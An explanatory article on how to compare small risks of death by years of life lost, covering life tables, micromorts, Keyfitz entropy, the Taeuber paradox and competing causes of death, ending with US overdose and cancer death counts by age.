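# Comparing small risks of death by years of life lost

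## Relative risk, probability of death and years of life

People who compare dangers usually state a risk of death as a ratio (a habit doubles the risk), a probability (an operation kills 1 patient in 10,000) or a length of time (a habit takes two years off the average life). Which of two dangers is worse often depends on the measure. Calculating the number of deaths from a ratio requires the death rate that it multiplies, and calculating the years of life lost from a number of deaths requires the ages of the dead. For instance, cancer killed 622,832 people in the United States in 2025, by a provisional count (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*), and drug overdoses killed 69,973 (Chivers, 2026, *US death rate hits record low*), but overdoses typically kill people decades younger. Converting between the measures takes a few quantities from demography and epidemiology,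 and one short formula.

### Rates, ratios and probabilities

The mortality rate, which demographers also call the hazard or the force of mortality, is the number of deaths per person per year at a given age. Ahmad and colleagues counted 51,738 deaths in 2025 among the roughly 46.6 million US residents aged 25 to 34, or 111.1 per 100,000. At ages 75 to 84 the rate was 4,087.4 per 100,000, about 37 times as high. A person's baseline risk is their death rate without the particular risk or remedy being considered.

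An absolute risk is a probability of death over a stated period, or the difference between two such probabilities. A relative risk is one group's probability of death divided by another's over the same period. In *Life with hazard ratios*, the blogger dynomight imagines a ten-year trial in which 10 percent of the control group and 8 percent of the treated group die. The treatment lowers the absolute risk by 2 percentage points, and the relative risk is 0.8.

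Relative risk depends on how long the study lasts. Everyone dies eventually, so in a long enough trial both groups reach 100 percent mortality and the relative risk approaches 1, however good the treatment. The hazard ratio avoids this problem by dividing the mortality rate in one group by the rate in the other at the same moment. Dynomight describes the hazard ratio at age 40 as something like the relative risk between ages 39.99 and 40.01.

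If the treatment in the imaginary trial lowers the mortality rate by a constant proportion, the hazard ratio is about 0.79, close to the relative risk because few people have died yet. By the time 90 percent of the controls have died, about 84 percent of the treated patients will have died too. The relative risk will then have risen to 0.93, while the hazard ratio will still be 0.79. Over a single year, at most ages, the two are so close that the difference doesn't matter.

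### Life tables and the two kinds of loss

Converting deaths into years of life lost requires a life table, which follows a hypothetical population from birth to death under one set of age-specific mortality rates. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) contains the newest one for the United States. It starts with 100,000 hypothetical births, applies the probability of dying at each year of age to those still alive, subtracts the deaths, and adds up the time that everyone lives. Of the 100,000, 98,027 reach their 30th birthday, and 124 of these die before their 31st. The 98,027 have 4,926,535 years left to live between them, an average of 50.3 each, which is the remaining life expectancy at 30. At 80, the 58,997 survivors have 552,320 years left between them, or 9.4 each.

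*Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (Sauerberg, 2026) expresses the same thing in continuous notation, where μ(x) is the mortality rate at age x. The share of people who survive to age x, ℓ(x), is e raised to minus the sum (strictly, the integral) of μ over all ages up to x. Remaining life expectancy, e(x), is the area under the survival curve beyond x, divided by ℓ(x). The mortality rates therefore determine everything else in the table.

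The figure of 50.3 years comes from a period life table, which Arias and colleagues call a "snapshot". It is the average number of years 30-year-olds would have left if they faced the death rates of 2024 at every age for the rest of their lives. In reality, death rates change over time. If they keep falling, as they did in every age group between 2024 and 2025, today's 30-year-olds will live more than 50.3 more years on average, and the table understates the years lost to an early death.

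Years of life lost adds up the remaining life expectancy at the age of each death from a cause. *Valuing the years of life lost due to COVID-19* (Devleesschauwer, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) traces the measure to work by Haenszel in the 1940s. The total depends on which table the analyst chooses to assign a loss to each age at death. *Reflection on modern methods*, a methods paper, calls such a table a loss function. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international comparison of causes of death and illness, uses a reference table that assigns about 69 years to a death at 20 and about 13 to a death at 80, according to *Covid-19 related excess mortality*. The US table for 2024 assigns 59.7 and 9.4.

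Loss of life expectancy is an average over everyone who runs a risk, including the great majority it does not kill. In *Catalog of risks*, Cohen and Lee (1979) calculated it for a long list of hazards, including radiation, accidents, overweight, tobacco and coffee. In *The risks you run*, Cohen (1981) explained the measure to consumers as the average number of days or years a risk subtracts from their life expectancy.

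Suppose that 100,000 people aged 30 each run a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. On average, ten of them die, each losing 50.3 years, for a total of 503 years of life lost. Spread across all 100,000 people, the loss of life expectancy is 0.005 years, or about 44 hours each. The same loss can therefore be correctly reported as about 50 years per death, 503 years in total or 44 hours per person. Published figures mix these denominators, so it is worth checking which one is in use. *The burden of premature mortality in Poland* (Maniecka-Bryła, Bryła and colleagues, 2015) used the 375,501 Polish death certificates of 2011 to calculate years lost both per death and per living person.

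### The cost of a small risk

In the example the size of the group cancels out, and what remains is the probability of death times the remaining life expectancy. The argument works for one person too. Let someone aged a, with remaining life expectancy e(a), run a risk that either kills at once, with probability p, or does no harm at all. With probability p the person has no more life. With probability 1 − p the person has e(a) more years on average, exactly as before. The new average is (1 − p) × e(a), and the loss is

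e(a) − (1 − p) × e(a) = p × e(a).

For an instantaneous risk, this holds for any p. For a risk that lasts some time, such as a year, it is an approximation that needs two corrections. First, people killed by the risk die on average about halfway through the year, so they lose roughly e(a) − ½ years. Second, a mortality rate of m kills slightly less than a share m of the people who face it for a year, because those who die early in the year are no longer at risk later. The exact share is 1 − e^(−m), which is close to m − m²/2. The second term is 0.05 percent of m when m is 0.001 and 2 percent of m when m is 0.04.

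Small probabilities can also be added with almost no error. Someone who runs one instantaneous risk of death, p, and then another, q, survives both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the expected loss is (p + q − pq) × e(a). If p and q are each 1 in 10,000, pq is 1 in 100 million, which is small enough to ignore.

### Ages 30 and 80

The two US mortality rates for 2025 can be applied to a person of 30 and a person of 80, the middle of each age group. If something doubles each person's mortality rate for one year, the 30-year-old's added risk is 0.00111, or 1 in 900, and the expected loss is 0.00111 × 50.3 years, or about 20 days. The 80-year-old's added risk is 0.0409, or about 1 in 24, and the expected loss is 0.0409 × 9.4 years, or 140 days. The corrections lower this to about 130 days, because at a rate of 0.0409, 4.0 percent of people die over the year, and they lose about 8.9 years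 each. At 30, the same corrections change the result by only about five hours.

Adding the same probability of death, 1 in 10,000, to each person's risk, instead of multiplying it by the same ratio, shortens life expectancy by nearly two days for the 30-year-old and about 8 hours for the 80-year-old. The younger person loses more than five times as much as the older one, whereas doubling each person's risk made the older one lose more than six times as much. The added 1 in 10,000 raises the 30-year-old's risk of death for the year by 9 percent and the 80-year-old's by a quarter of 1 percent.

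The ages in between follow the same pattern. In the table below, each mortality rate is the 2025 average for the ten-year age group around the age given, and the remaining life expectancies are from the 2024 life table.

| Age | Mortality rate (per 100,000) | Remaining life expectancy (years) | Cost of doubling the rate for a year | Cost of an added 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 111.1 | 50.3 | 20 days | 44 hours |
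| 40 | 204.4 | 41.0 | 30 days | 36 hours |
| 50 | 380.7 | 32.0 | 44 days | 28 hours |
| 60 | 843.8 | 23.6 | 71 days | 21 hours |
| 70 | 1,743.0 | 16.0 | 98 days | 14 hours |
| 80 | 4,087.4 | 9.4 | 131 days | 8 hours |

The expected years of life lost to a fixed probability of death fall with age because remaining life expectancy falls. The loss from doubling the mortality rate is roughly μ(x) × e(x), the mortality rate times remaining life expectancy, which could rise or fall with age. It rises here because the mortality rate grows 37-fold between 30 and 80, while remaining life expectancy shrinks only about fivefold.

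Goldstein and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Do Formal Demography?*, proved that the product of the mortality rate and remaining life expectancy rises with age wherever the reciprocal of the mortality rate, plotted against age, curves upward from that age on. This condition holds for the Gompertz curve, the standard approximation to adult mortality, in which the rate grows by a fixed percentage with each year of age. A vaccine that cuts everyone's risk of dying by the same proportion can therefore save the most years of life per dose among the oldest, even though they have the fewest years left.

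The pattern has exceptions. Goldstein and Wachter find that adding a constant background risk of 0.005 a year to one such Gompertz curve makes the product fall until about age 34 and then rise. Childhood is a more familiar exception. In the 2024 table, a newborn has a 0.55 percent probability of dying within a year, and doubling that probability would reduce life expectancy by about 160 days. Doubling a ten-year-old's probability would reduce life expectancy by less than three days.

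The figures for 30 and 80 are also rough, because they use ten-year averages and the risk of death rises steeply over ten years. Arias and colleagues put the probability of dying in the year after the 80th birthday at 4.6 percent, and with that figure the doubling takes about 150 days of life instead of 130. For the 30-year-old, the single-year figure gives 23 days instead of 20, so the 80-year-old still loses more.

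### The micromort

Probabilities with four or five zeros after the decimal point are hard to read, and Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, proposed a unit for them. Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, defined a micromort as a one-in-a-million probability of death. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, date his suggestion earlier, to the 1970s, and Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* dates the word to 1980. To give patients a point of comparison, Howard cited the risk of death from motor vehicles, about 270 micromorts a year.

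The same formula converts micromorts to time. Fifty years contain about 26.3 million minutes, so a person with 50 years left loses about 26 minutes of life expectancy per micromort. The 80-year-old in the table loses about five minutes. Since small risks add, Howard's 270 micromorts would reduce the first person's life expectancy by about five days and the second's by about 22 hours.

Spiegelhalter (2012), in *Understanding uncertainty*, calculated the loss for a British man of 22, who could expect to live about 57 more years, or a million half-hours. A micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, therefore reduces his life expectancy by half an hour. Spiegelhalter calls this amount a microlife and uses it as a unit for chronic risks such as smoking.

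The figure of 26 minutes is an expectation, the average of all the possible outcomes weighted by probability, and it need not be one of those outcomes. If a million 30-year-olds each run a risk of one micromort, on average one of them dies and loses about 50 years, and the other 999,999 lose nothing.

The 50 years are also an average. In the US table, 1.6 percent of 30-year-olds die before they reach 40, and 45 percent live to at least 85, so the person who dies might otherwise have lived a few more years or sixty. The formula also assumes that the people a risk kills would otherwise have lived as long as others their age. If the risk mostly kills people who were already ill, they had fewer years left, and p × e(a) overestimates the years lost.

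Spiegelhalter doubts that acute risks should be expressed as lost time. A motorcyclist who gets home safely carries no loss into the next day, whereas a smoker's losses accumulate. Smoking is also difficult to measure with p × e(a), because that formula applies to a one-time risk. A habit that multiplies the mortality rate for the rest of a person's life changes every later row of the life table, so the years lost depend on how the deaths are distributed across all those ages.

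## Life-table theory: what baseline death rates imply for years gained

Cutting every mortality rate by 10 percent would add about 1.3 years to life expectancy at birth for US males, according to dynomight's calculation. A 10 percent increase in their current life expectancy of 75.8 years would be nearly 7.6 years. The gain is smaller because mortality rates rise steeply with age, so someone who avoids death at 80 soon faces a higher risk. Between ages 60 and 80, the 2025 US rates from Ahmad and colleagues rise by about 8 percent with each year of age. A 10 percent cut therefore gives people the mortality rate of someone about 1.3 years younger, and they reach each level of risk about 1.3 years later.

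### Two games of Russian roulette

Dynomight imagines two populations in which people die only by playing Russian roulette. In one, everybody starts at 75 and plays once a day, with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver. They survive three days on average. Removing one bullet halves their mortality rate and raises the average to six days, which adds only three days to a life of 75 years.

In the other population, people play once a day from birth, with two bullets in a revolver that has 54,786 chambers. They also live 75 years on average. Removing one bullet again halves the mortality rate, but here life expectancy doubles to 150 years, because a person who escapes a bullet usually waits decades for the next one.

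Both populations have the same life expectancy and the same relative fall in mortality, so these two facts aren't enough to work out the gain. The gain also depends on how widely deaths are spread across ages. Real populations lie between the two games, and Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, derived a number that shows where.

### Deriving H

Let c be the share by which all mortality rates fall, so that c is 0.01 for a 1 percent cut. The survival curve ℓ(x) is e raised to minus the sum of the mortality rates up to age x. Multiplying every rate by 1 − c multiplies this sum by 1 − c, so the new survival curve is the old one raised to a power:

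new ℓ(x) = ℓ(x)^(1 − c).

If 50 percent of people used to reach a given age, 53.6 percent reach it after a 10 percent cut in death rates. Survival rises only from 99 to 99.1 percent at an age almost everyone already reached, because there are few deaths to prevent, and from 1 to 1.6 percent at an age few people reached. Nearly all the improvement comes at ages when many people have died and many are still alive, which in rich countries is a short stretch of life.

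Life expectancy at birth is the area under the survival curve, so the gain is the area between the old curve and the new one. For small c, ℓ(x)^(1 − c) is very close to ℓ(x) − c × ℓ(x) × ln ℓ(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the last term adds to survival. Summing it over all ages and dividing by the original life expectancy gives

proportional gain in life expectancy ≈ c × H, where H = −∫ ℓ(x) ln ℓ(x) dx ÷ ∫ ℓ(x) dx.

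H is thus the percentage rise in life expectancy from a 1 percent fall in mortality rates at all ages. Demographers call H the Keyfitz entropy, and its numerator has the same form as entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of information.

Three simple survival curves show how H varies. If the mortality rate is a constant m at all ages, then ℓ(x) is e^(−mx) and −ln ℓ(x) is mx. The numerator and denominator are both 1/m, so H is 1, and a 1 percent fall in mortality lengthens life by 1 percent, as in the game with the giant revolver. If the survival curve is a straight line from 1 at birth down to 0 at a maximum age ω, the numerator is ω/4 and the denominator is ω/2, so H is one-half. If everyone dies at the same age, ℓ(x) is 1 until that age and 0 afterwards. The numerator is then 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and later ages add nothing once everyone has died, so H is 0. The people who start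 playing at 75 come very close to this case.

Keyfitz calculated that H fell from 0.3272 in 1930 to 0.2073 in 1964 for US males, and from 0.2932 to 0.1571 for US females. Dynomight's figure for US males today is 0.17. Vaupel (1985), in *How Change in Age-Specific Mortality Affects Life Expectancy*, calculated 0.153 for Swedish males and 0.126 for Swedish females in 1982, and attributed the long decline largely to fewer deaths in infancy, when a death takes away the most years of life. Aburto (2020), in *Dynamics of life expectancy and life span equality*, describes the same trend over two centuries, with ages at death becoming more alike as people live longer.

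A low H also means that large differences in mortality can go with modest differences in lifespan. Keyfitz observed that in countries with low death rates, male mortality was typically about 50 percent higher than female mortality at a given age, while women's life expectancy was only about 10 percent longer. The formula predicts roughly this difference when H is about 0.2. Dynomight applies the same reasoning to mice, for which H is perhaps 0.45. If a drug had the same constant hazard ratio in mice and humans, which would have to be established by biological evidence, the percentage increase in lifespan would be about three times as large in mice.

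### H as years lost at death

Vaupel found a more intuitive way to write H. Since −ln ℓ(x) is the sum of the mortality rates at all ages before x, the numerator of H pairs each year of life with all the earlier risks that a person had to survive to live it. Grouping the same pairs by the age of the risk instead gives

H × e(0) = ∫ μ(x) ℓ(x) e(x) dx.

Here μ(x)ℓ(x) is the share of newborns who die at age x, and e(x) is remaining life expectancy at age x. The right-hand side is therefore the average remaining life expectancy at the age of death, or the average years lost per death.

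For US males, dynomight estimates that the average person loses 12.93 years of life by dying when they do, or 0.17 times the life expectancy of 75.8 years. Preventing 10 percent of deaths at every age therefore adds about a tenth of that, or 1.3 years. Conversions of published hazard ratios into time start from the same 12.93 years.

Two countries with similar life expectancy can differ in the average number of years lost per death. Andreev, Zhang and colleagues (2009) found that the United States had a life expectancy close to that of England and Wales but lost more years per death, because it had excess mortality from various causes before age 65.

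In *Targetting Lifesaving*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) derived H by imagining that each person is saved from death once and then faces the ordinary mortality rates for their age. This raises life expectancy by the proportion H. For Swedish males in 1982, H was 0.15 and life expectancy was about 72 years, so being saved once would add about 11 years on average.

Their method also shows why c × H is only an approximation for a cut in mortality rates. If half of all people are saved from death exactly once, the proportional gain in life expectancy is exactly half of H. Halving the mortality rate adds more, because it can save the same person more than once. With a constant mortality rate, the first rescues add 50 percent to life expectancy, the second 25 percent, the third 12.5 percent, and so on, which adds up to the doubling in the game with the giant revolver. When c is small, hardly anyone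 is saved twice, so the difference is negligible.

As H falls, each 1 percent cut in mortality adds a smaller percentage to life expectancy, but it need not add fewer years, because the life expectancy that H multiplies is growing. Vaupel showed that when mortality follows a Gompertz curve, a steady fall of 1 percent a year at all ages adds about the same number of years in each century. The gain is about 12.5 years a century if mortality rises by 8 percent per year of age, and 8.4 years if it rises by 12 percent.

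This complicates dynomight's warning that people with healthy habits probably have a lower "personal" entropy and so gain less from further improvement. On a Gompertz curve, someone whose habits have already cut their mortality by the same proportion at every age gains a smaller percentage of life expectancy from the next improvement, but nearly as many years. The warning applies better to people whose habits mainly protect them from early deaths, such as careful drivers, because they have less risk of early death left to remove.

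The formula also shows at which ages a percentage cut in mortality matters most. Doubling a US adult's mortality rate for a year reduces life expectancy more at 80 than at 30. For a whole population, the effect also depends on the share still alive, ℓ(x), which falls with age. In Vaupel's table for Swedish females in 1982, 13 of every 100,000 die at age 10, losing about 900 years in total. At 80, more than 3,600 die, losing 28,000 years. A 1 percent fall in mortality over one decade of life would have added the most life expectancy between ages 74 and 84 for Swedish females, and between 67 and 77 for males. Preventing a fixed 100 deaths, by contrast, would add the most in the first decade of life.

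A life table has a larger share of old people than most real populations, so it overstates how much old age contributes to the years saved now. In the 1979 US life table, mortality above age 65 accounted for about half of the rise in life expectancy from a 1 percent cut in death rates at every age. If 1 percent of the actual deaths at every age that year had been prevented, only about 36 percent of the life-years saved would have come from people over 65.

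### Dividing H among causes of death

The mortality rate at each age is the sum of the rates from cancer, heart disease, accidents and everything else. The survival curve is therefore the product of separate curves, one for each cause. The curve for cause i, ℓᵢ(x), gives the share of people who would reach age x if that cause were the only one. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, H splits into one part per cause:

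Hᵢ = −∫ ℓ(x) ln ℓᵢ(x) dx ÷ ∫ ℓ(x) dx.

Each part is the percentage rise in life expectancy from a 1 percent fall in the mortality rate from that cause, and the parts add up exactly to H. Keyfitz's figures for US males include the following:

| Cause of death | H in 1930 | H in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular and kidney disease | 0.0636 | 0.0840 |
| Cancer | 0.0186 | 0.0302 |
| Violence other than motor vehicles | 0.0327 | 0.0192 |
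| Certain diseases of infancy | 0.0311 | 0.0170 |
| Motor vehicles | 0.0120 | 0.0129 |
| Influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis | 0.0370 | 0.0078 |
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | 0.0194 | 0.0012 |
| All causes, including those not listed | 0.3272 | 0.2073 |

A 1 percent fall in cancer mortality would have raised male life expectancy in 1964 by 0.03 percent. Vaupel and Yashin convert a nearly identical figure for Italian females in the same year into about 8 days of life.

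Keyfitz proposed using these numbers to allocate money for medical research. If the same sum could eliminate a fraction Dᵢ of the deaths from one cause or Dⱼ of the deaths from another, it should go to the cause with the larger H × D, provided life expectancy is the right criterion. By the 1964 figures for males, preventing 1 percent of cancer deaths would raise life expectancy as much as preventing 2.3 percent of motor vehicle deaths.

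### Eliminating cancer and the Taeuber paradox

Demographers use a cause-eliminated life table to estimate the effect of abolishing a cause of death. They set the mortality rate from that cause to zero at every age, leave all other rates unchanged, and recalculate the survival curve. The gain is the new life expectancy minus the old one. At 1964 rates, eliminating cancer would have added 2.265 years, or about 3 percent, to the life expectancy of US males.

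The years gained by eliminating a cause of death have to be calculated age by age. *Long-Term Effects of Interventions to Improve Survival in Mixed Populations* (Shepard and Zeckhauser, 1980) illustrates the error that comes from using a single overall death rate. In 1960, white males in the United States died of causes other than cardiovascular and kidney disease at an overall rate of 67 per 10,000 a year. If this rate applied at every age, life expectancy without cardiovascular disease would be 149 years. But the people who die of cardiovascular disease are older than average, so if they were spared they would face high death rates from other causes. Taking age into account, the statistician Chin Long Chiang calculated that life expectancy would rise from 67.3 to 79.0 years.

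Cancer caused nearly 18 percent of US deaths when Keyfitz was writing, so it seems odd that curing it would raise life expectancy by only 3 percent. One could argue that a cure would lower mortality by 18 percent, or that it would achieve nothing, because everybody dies of something and a cure would only give people "the opportunity to die of heart disease". Keyfitz named this conflict the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

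He answered that the benefit depends on how long it takes for those spared to die of something else. If a cure prevented the 30,000 cancer deaths expected in the next month, only about 24 of the people saved would die of other causes before the month was over. At first, then, the argument for 18 percent is nearly right. As the years pass, the people saved grow old and other diseases kill more and more of them. Once the population has stabilized, with a constant number of births, yearly deaths again equal yearly births, as they did before the cure. But people now live about 3 percent longer, so the population is about 3 percent larger and the death rate per person about 3 percent lower.

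The same reasoning explains why preventing some causes of death in the past added many more years of life. Tuberculosis and childbirth killed people who would otherwise have had decades to live. In *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, Keyfitz notes that the remaining causes "crowd one on the other", leaving little time between escaping one and dying of the next.

Eliminating a disease that kills young adults can add many years to life expectancy. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* used records from the Agincourt district, where HIV and tuberculosis deaths peaked in 2004–2007. Eliminating both diseases at that time would have added 10 years to life expectancy at age 15 for males and 14.7 years for females. By 2017–2018, after mortality from both had fallen, the gain would have been 3.0 years for males and 2.7 for females.

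### Baseline risk and the value of a fixed cut

So far the cuts have been percentages of the mortality rate. The gain from a fixed cut, such as 1 death per 1,000 people a year, depends much more on the baseline rate. If the mortality rate is again a constant m, life expectancy is 1/m. At a rate of 0.01 a year, people live 100 years on average. Removing 0.001 leaves a rate of 0.009 and raises life expectancy to 111 years, a gain of 11. At a rate of 0.1, people live 10 years on average, and the same cut adds only a tenth of a year.

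| Constant mortality rate per year | Life expectancy (years) | Years gained by removing 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 11 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 500 |

When the baseline mortality rate is ten times lower, the same absolute cut in it adds about a hundred times as many years of life. One factor of ten arises because people with a lower mortality rate live longer and so benefit from the cut for longer. The other arises because a person who escapes death has about ten times as long left to live. For a risk that someone runs only once, only the second factor applies. One micromort reduces life expectancy by 53 minutes when the mortality rate is 0.01 per year and by about 5 minutes when it is 0.1.

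These are expected years of life gained, and what people would pay for the same cut in risk need not rise or fall with them. A person with a high baseline risk may gain few years from the cut but still value it highly.

In real populations, mortality is lowest in late childhood. Ahmad and colleagues give a rate of 14.0 per 100,000 for US children aged 5 to 14 in 2025, against 12,787.5 for people aged 85 and older. If people's mortality rate stayed at the children's rate as they aged, their life expectancy would be 1 divided by 0.00014, or about 7,100 years, and half of them would still be alive after about 4,950. A micromort would reduce their life expectancy by 0.0071 years, or 2.6 days, compared with about 26 minutes for someone with 50 years left.

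For people with a constant mortality rate of 140 micromorts a year, risks that seem minor now would matter much more. Adding Howard's figure for motor vehicles, 270 micromorts a year, would reduce their life expectancy from 7,100 years to about 2,400. H would be 1, and lowering all their mortality by 10 percent would add nearly 800 years, compared with 1.3 for US males today.

### How causes interact

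Removing one cause of death raises the years gained from removing another, because the same cut in the death rate adds more years when the baseline is lower. Suppose that two diseases each kill at a constant rate of 0.005 a year and everything else kills at 0.01. The total rate is 0.02, and life expectancy is 50 years. Removing either disease alone raises life expectancy to 66.7 years, a gain of 16.7. Removing the other as well raises it to 100, a further gain of 33.3 years. The second gain is twice the first, although both diseases kill at the same rate.

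Keyfitz considered it a flaw of cause-eliminated life tables that the gains from removing causes separately do not add up to the gain from removing them together. The result for several kinds of cancer, for example, depends on whether the analyst eliminates them one by one or all at once. His Hᵢ avoids this problem for small changes in death rates, but it misses the interaction between causes when the changes are large. Using the 1964 figures, multiplying the cardiovascular Hᵢ by 100 predicts a gain of 8.4 percent in life expectancy from eliminating these diseases, while Chiang's full calculation for white males in 1960 gives 17 percent. For cancer, both methods give about 3 percent, which Keyfitz called a coincidence.

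Preventing deaths at one age also increases the gain from preventing them at later ages. Dynomight points out that a remedy for people over 60 would have added little to life expectancy in a prehistoric band, where few people lived that long. Such remedies have since become valuable because fewer people die young.

Beltran-Sanchez, Preston and Canudas-Romo, in *An integrated approach to cause-of-death analysis*, found that declining cancer mortality helped to raise life expectancy in the United States between 1970 and 2000, yet cancer was responsible for more years of life lost in 2000 than in 1970. This can happen when mortality from other causes also falls. More people then live to the ages at which cancer is common, and those spared cancer can expect to live longer afterwards.

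The years lost to a disease therefore depend partly on death rates from other causes. They can rise even while doctors are making progress against the disease, because progress against other diseases lowers those rates.

### Are causes of death independent?

A cause-eliminated life table rests on the assumption that people saved from a cause of death gain, on average, the normal remaining life expectancy for their age, as Vaupel (2005) explains in *Lifesaving, lifetimes and lifetables*. In one of his examples, treatment saves 1 percent of an age group whose members would normally have ten years left, but everyone saved dies a year later. The life table would show an average gain of a tenth of a year per person in the group, ten times the real gain. Demographers usually state the assumption as independence between competing risks, meaning that people who would have died of cancer are as likely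 as others of their age to die of something else. Current research still relies on this assumption, including *The decline of ‘Deaths of Despair’ in Italy*, which estimates how many years life expectancy would gain without particular causes of death.

Keyfitz thought that dependence was most often positive, with people saved from cancer more susceptible than average to heart disease and other illnesses. If so, they would die sooner than the life table assumes, and both the 2.265 years for cancer and the values of H would be upper limits.

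Shepard and Zeckhauser collected evidence that high risks from different causes tend to occur together. Regions of Massachusetts with unexpectedly high mortality from one cause also tended to have high mortality from several others. People who had had one cancer faced one and a half to two times the expected risk of certain other cancers. In their analysis, a treatment that mostly saves high-risk people leaves more of them in the population, which raises mortality at later ages. In one of their models, a mobile cardiac care unit raises the share of 75-year-old men who have already had a heart attack from 12 to 15 percent.

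The error can be very large in principle. In an extreme example, Shepard and Zeckhauser assume that a tiny group of reckless drivers suffers all the deaths from motor accidents, and that air bags halve the chance of dying in a crash. A standard calculation gives a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years, but the true gain is a tenth of that because the drivers whom the air bags save go on crashing. Under the milder assumption that heavy drinkers have ten times the normal accident rate, air bags raise heavy drinkers' share of the male population only from 2.6 to 2.8 percent.

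Vaupel's 1985 paper suggests that moderate differences between people matter less than the extreme example implies. He gave each person a fixed "frailty", a number that multiplies their mortality rate throughout life, and calculated how much longer people saved from death would live. His best guess for the variance in frailty was 0.25, but even with a variance of 1, at the top of the range he thought plausible, H for Swedish females fell by less than a third, from 0.127 to 0.091. The loss could be greater for particular diseases. For example, 50-year-olds who survived an otherwise fatal heart attack would have 18.0 years left instead of 30.7 if they faced five times the normal mortality rate for the rest of their lives.

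Data on the actual health of people who die from each cause are harder to find. In *Gains in life expectancy after elimination of major causes of death* (1999), Mackenbach, Kunst and colleagues searched 5,975 Dutch death certificates from 1990 for other chronic conditions that had arisen independently of the fatal one and could have led to death later. They found 46 such conditions per 100 deaths, with the fewest among people who had died of cancer. Compared with cancer deaths, the odds that a certificate listed a condition other than cancer, cardiovascular disease or chronic obstructive lung disease, most often diabetes or dementia, were 2.5 times as high for deaths from cardiovascular disease and 4.6 times as high for deaths from respiratory disease.

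Mackenbach and colleagues then recalculated the gains, assuming that these differences in illness corresponded to differences in later mortality. By the conventional method, eliminating cardiovascular disease would add 4.93 years for Dutch men and eliminating cancer would add 3.83. The correction reduced the cardiovascular gain to 4.02 years and removed most of its lead over cancer. It also halved the gain from eliminating respiratory disease, from 0.82 to 0.41 years. For women, the gain from eliminating cardiovascular disease fell from 4.52 to 3.37 years, almost the same as the 3.38 for cancer.

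The correction is only relative, because death certificates describe only the dead, and Mackenbach and colleagues could not compare the dead with living people of the same age. They left the cancer figure at 3.83 years and adjusted the others around it, so they could not estimate how much too high the cancer figure itself is. The result also depends on how long the extra risk lasts. When they assumed that it shrank by 10 percent each year after the rescue, the cardiovascular gain for men was 4.34 years. Either way, the conventional method exaggerated the advantage of curing heart disease over curing cancer.

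Keyfitz's upper limit holds only if the people saved are in worse health than average. Shepard and Zeckhauser give air safety as a likely exception, since passengers are richer and somewhat healthier than other people of their age, so a life table would understate the gain from preventing crashes. They also describe two cases in which the life table would be accurate. In one, an intervention lowers everybody's mortality rate by the same amount, as reducing the risk of nuclear war might. In the other, it brings everyone down to the same level of risk, as a vaccine might if the disease had caused all the differences in risk between people.

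The limit can also fail if the disease contributes to deaths recorded under another cause. Heart disease may hasten the death of a patient with chronic lung disease, and curing it would then help that patient too. For a deliberately generous estimate, Mackenbach and colleagues assumed that eliminating cardiovascular disease would also save everyone who had it when they died of another cause. This raised the corrected gain for men from 4.02 to 4.55 years, still below the conventional 4.93, so the upper limit held in this case, at least relative to cancer.

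Mackenbach and colleagues concluded that competing causes of death should reduce the benefit of acting on shared risk factors less than the benefit of treating one disease at an advanced stage. Smoking, for example, raises the risk of lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease, so a smoker who survives one of them after surgery is still in danger from the others. Someone who never smokes avoids the extra risk of all three.

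Keyfitz raised a deeper version of the same objection. If cancer and heart disease are only different effects of cell ageing, then curing either one may achieve little, and medicine should attack ageing itself. Vaupel's Gompertz calculations suggest how large the gain from that could be. If mortality rose by 8 percent with each year of age instead of 12 percent, death rates at all ages would have to increase nearly 14-fold to bring life expectancy back to its original level.

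## Death records: overdose, accidents and cancer ranked two ways

Cancer killed 619,876 people in the United States in 2024 (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Mortality in the United States, 2024*). Drug overdoses killed 79,384 (Garnett and Miniño, 2026, *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024*), or about one person for every eight who died of cancer. But cancer took only about three times as many years of life, because overdoses typically kill people decades younger. The exact ratio depends on the method used to estimate how long the dead would otherwise have lived.

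### Deaths by cause and age

Heart disease led the official ranking of causes of death in 2024, with 683,491 deaths. Cancer came second, and unintentional injuries, or accidents, came third with 197,449. The ranking does not list overdoses separately. Official statistics classify them by intent, and 91.6 percent of those in 2024, about 72,700 deaths, were unintentional and so counted as accidents. Most of the rest were suicides. The accident category also includes falls, motor vehicle crashes, drownings and fires, according to USAFacts' *Why are accidental deaths rising?*

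A cause's rank depends partly on how broadly statisticians define it. If they counted overdoses separately from accidents, overdoses would rank eighth, between diabetes and kidney disease, and the remaining accidents would drop from third place to fifth. If they split cancer into lung cancer, breast cancer and so on, cancer would lose second place.

Ahmad and colleagues give a provisional count of 184,265 deaths from accidents in 2025. The count will probably rise, because these deaths take longer to investigate and report. By that year's provisional counts, the ratio of cancer deaths to overdose deaths had grown to nearly nine to one. The latest provisional estimate from the CDC, the US public health agency, is 67,798 overdose deaths in the 12 months to March 2026, 12.3 percent fewer than in the previous 12. In *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*,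 Jennings (2026) found that deaths fell in 842 counties and rose in 430. He could not determine the trend for nearly half of all counties, because the CDC withholds counts between one and nine.

The age pattern matters more than the total when calculating years of life lost. The last column below shows Garnett and Miniño's count of overdose deaths in 2024 divided by Xu and colleagues' count of deaths from all causes at the same ages.

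| Age | Overdose deaths | Overdose deaths per 100,000 | Share of all deaths at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 3,810 | 8.5 | 12.7% |
| 25–34 | 14,131 | 30.4 | 24.4% |
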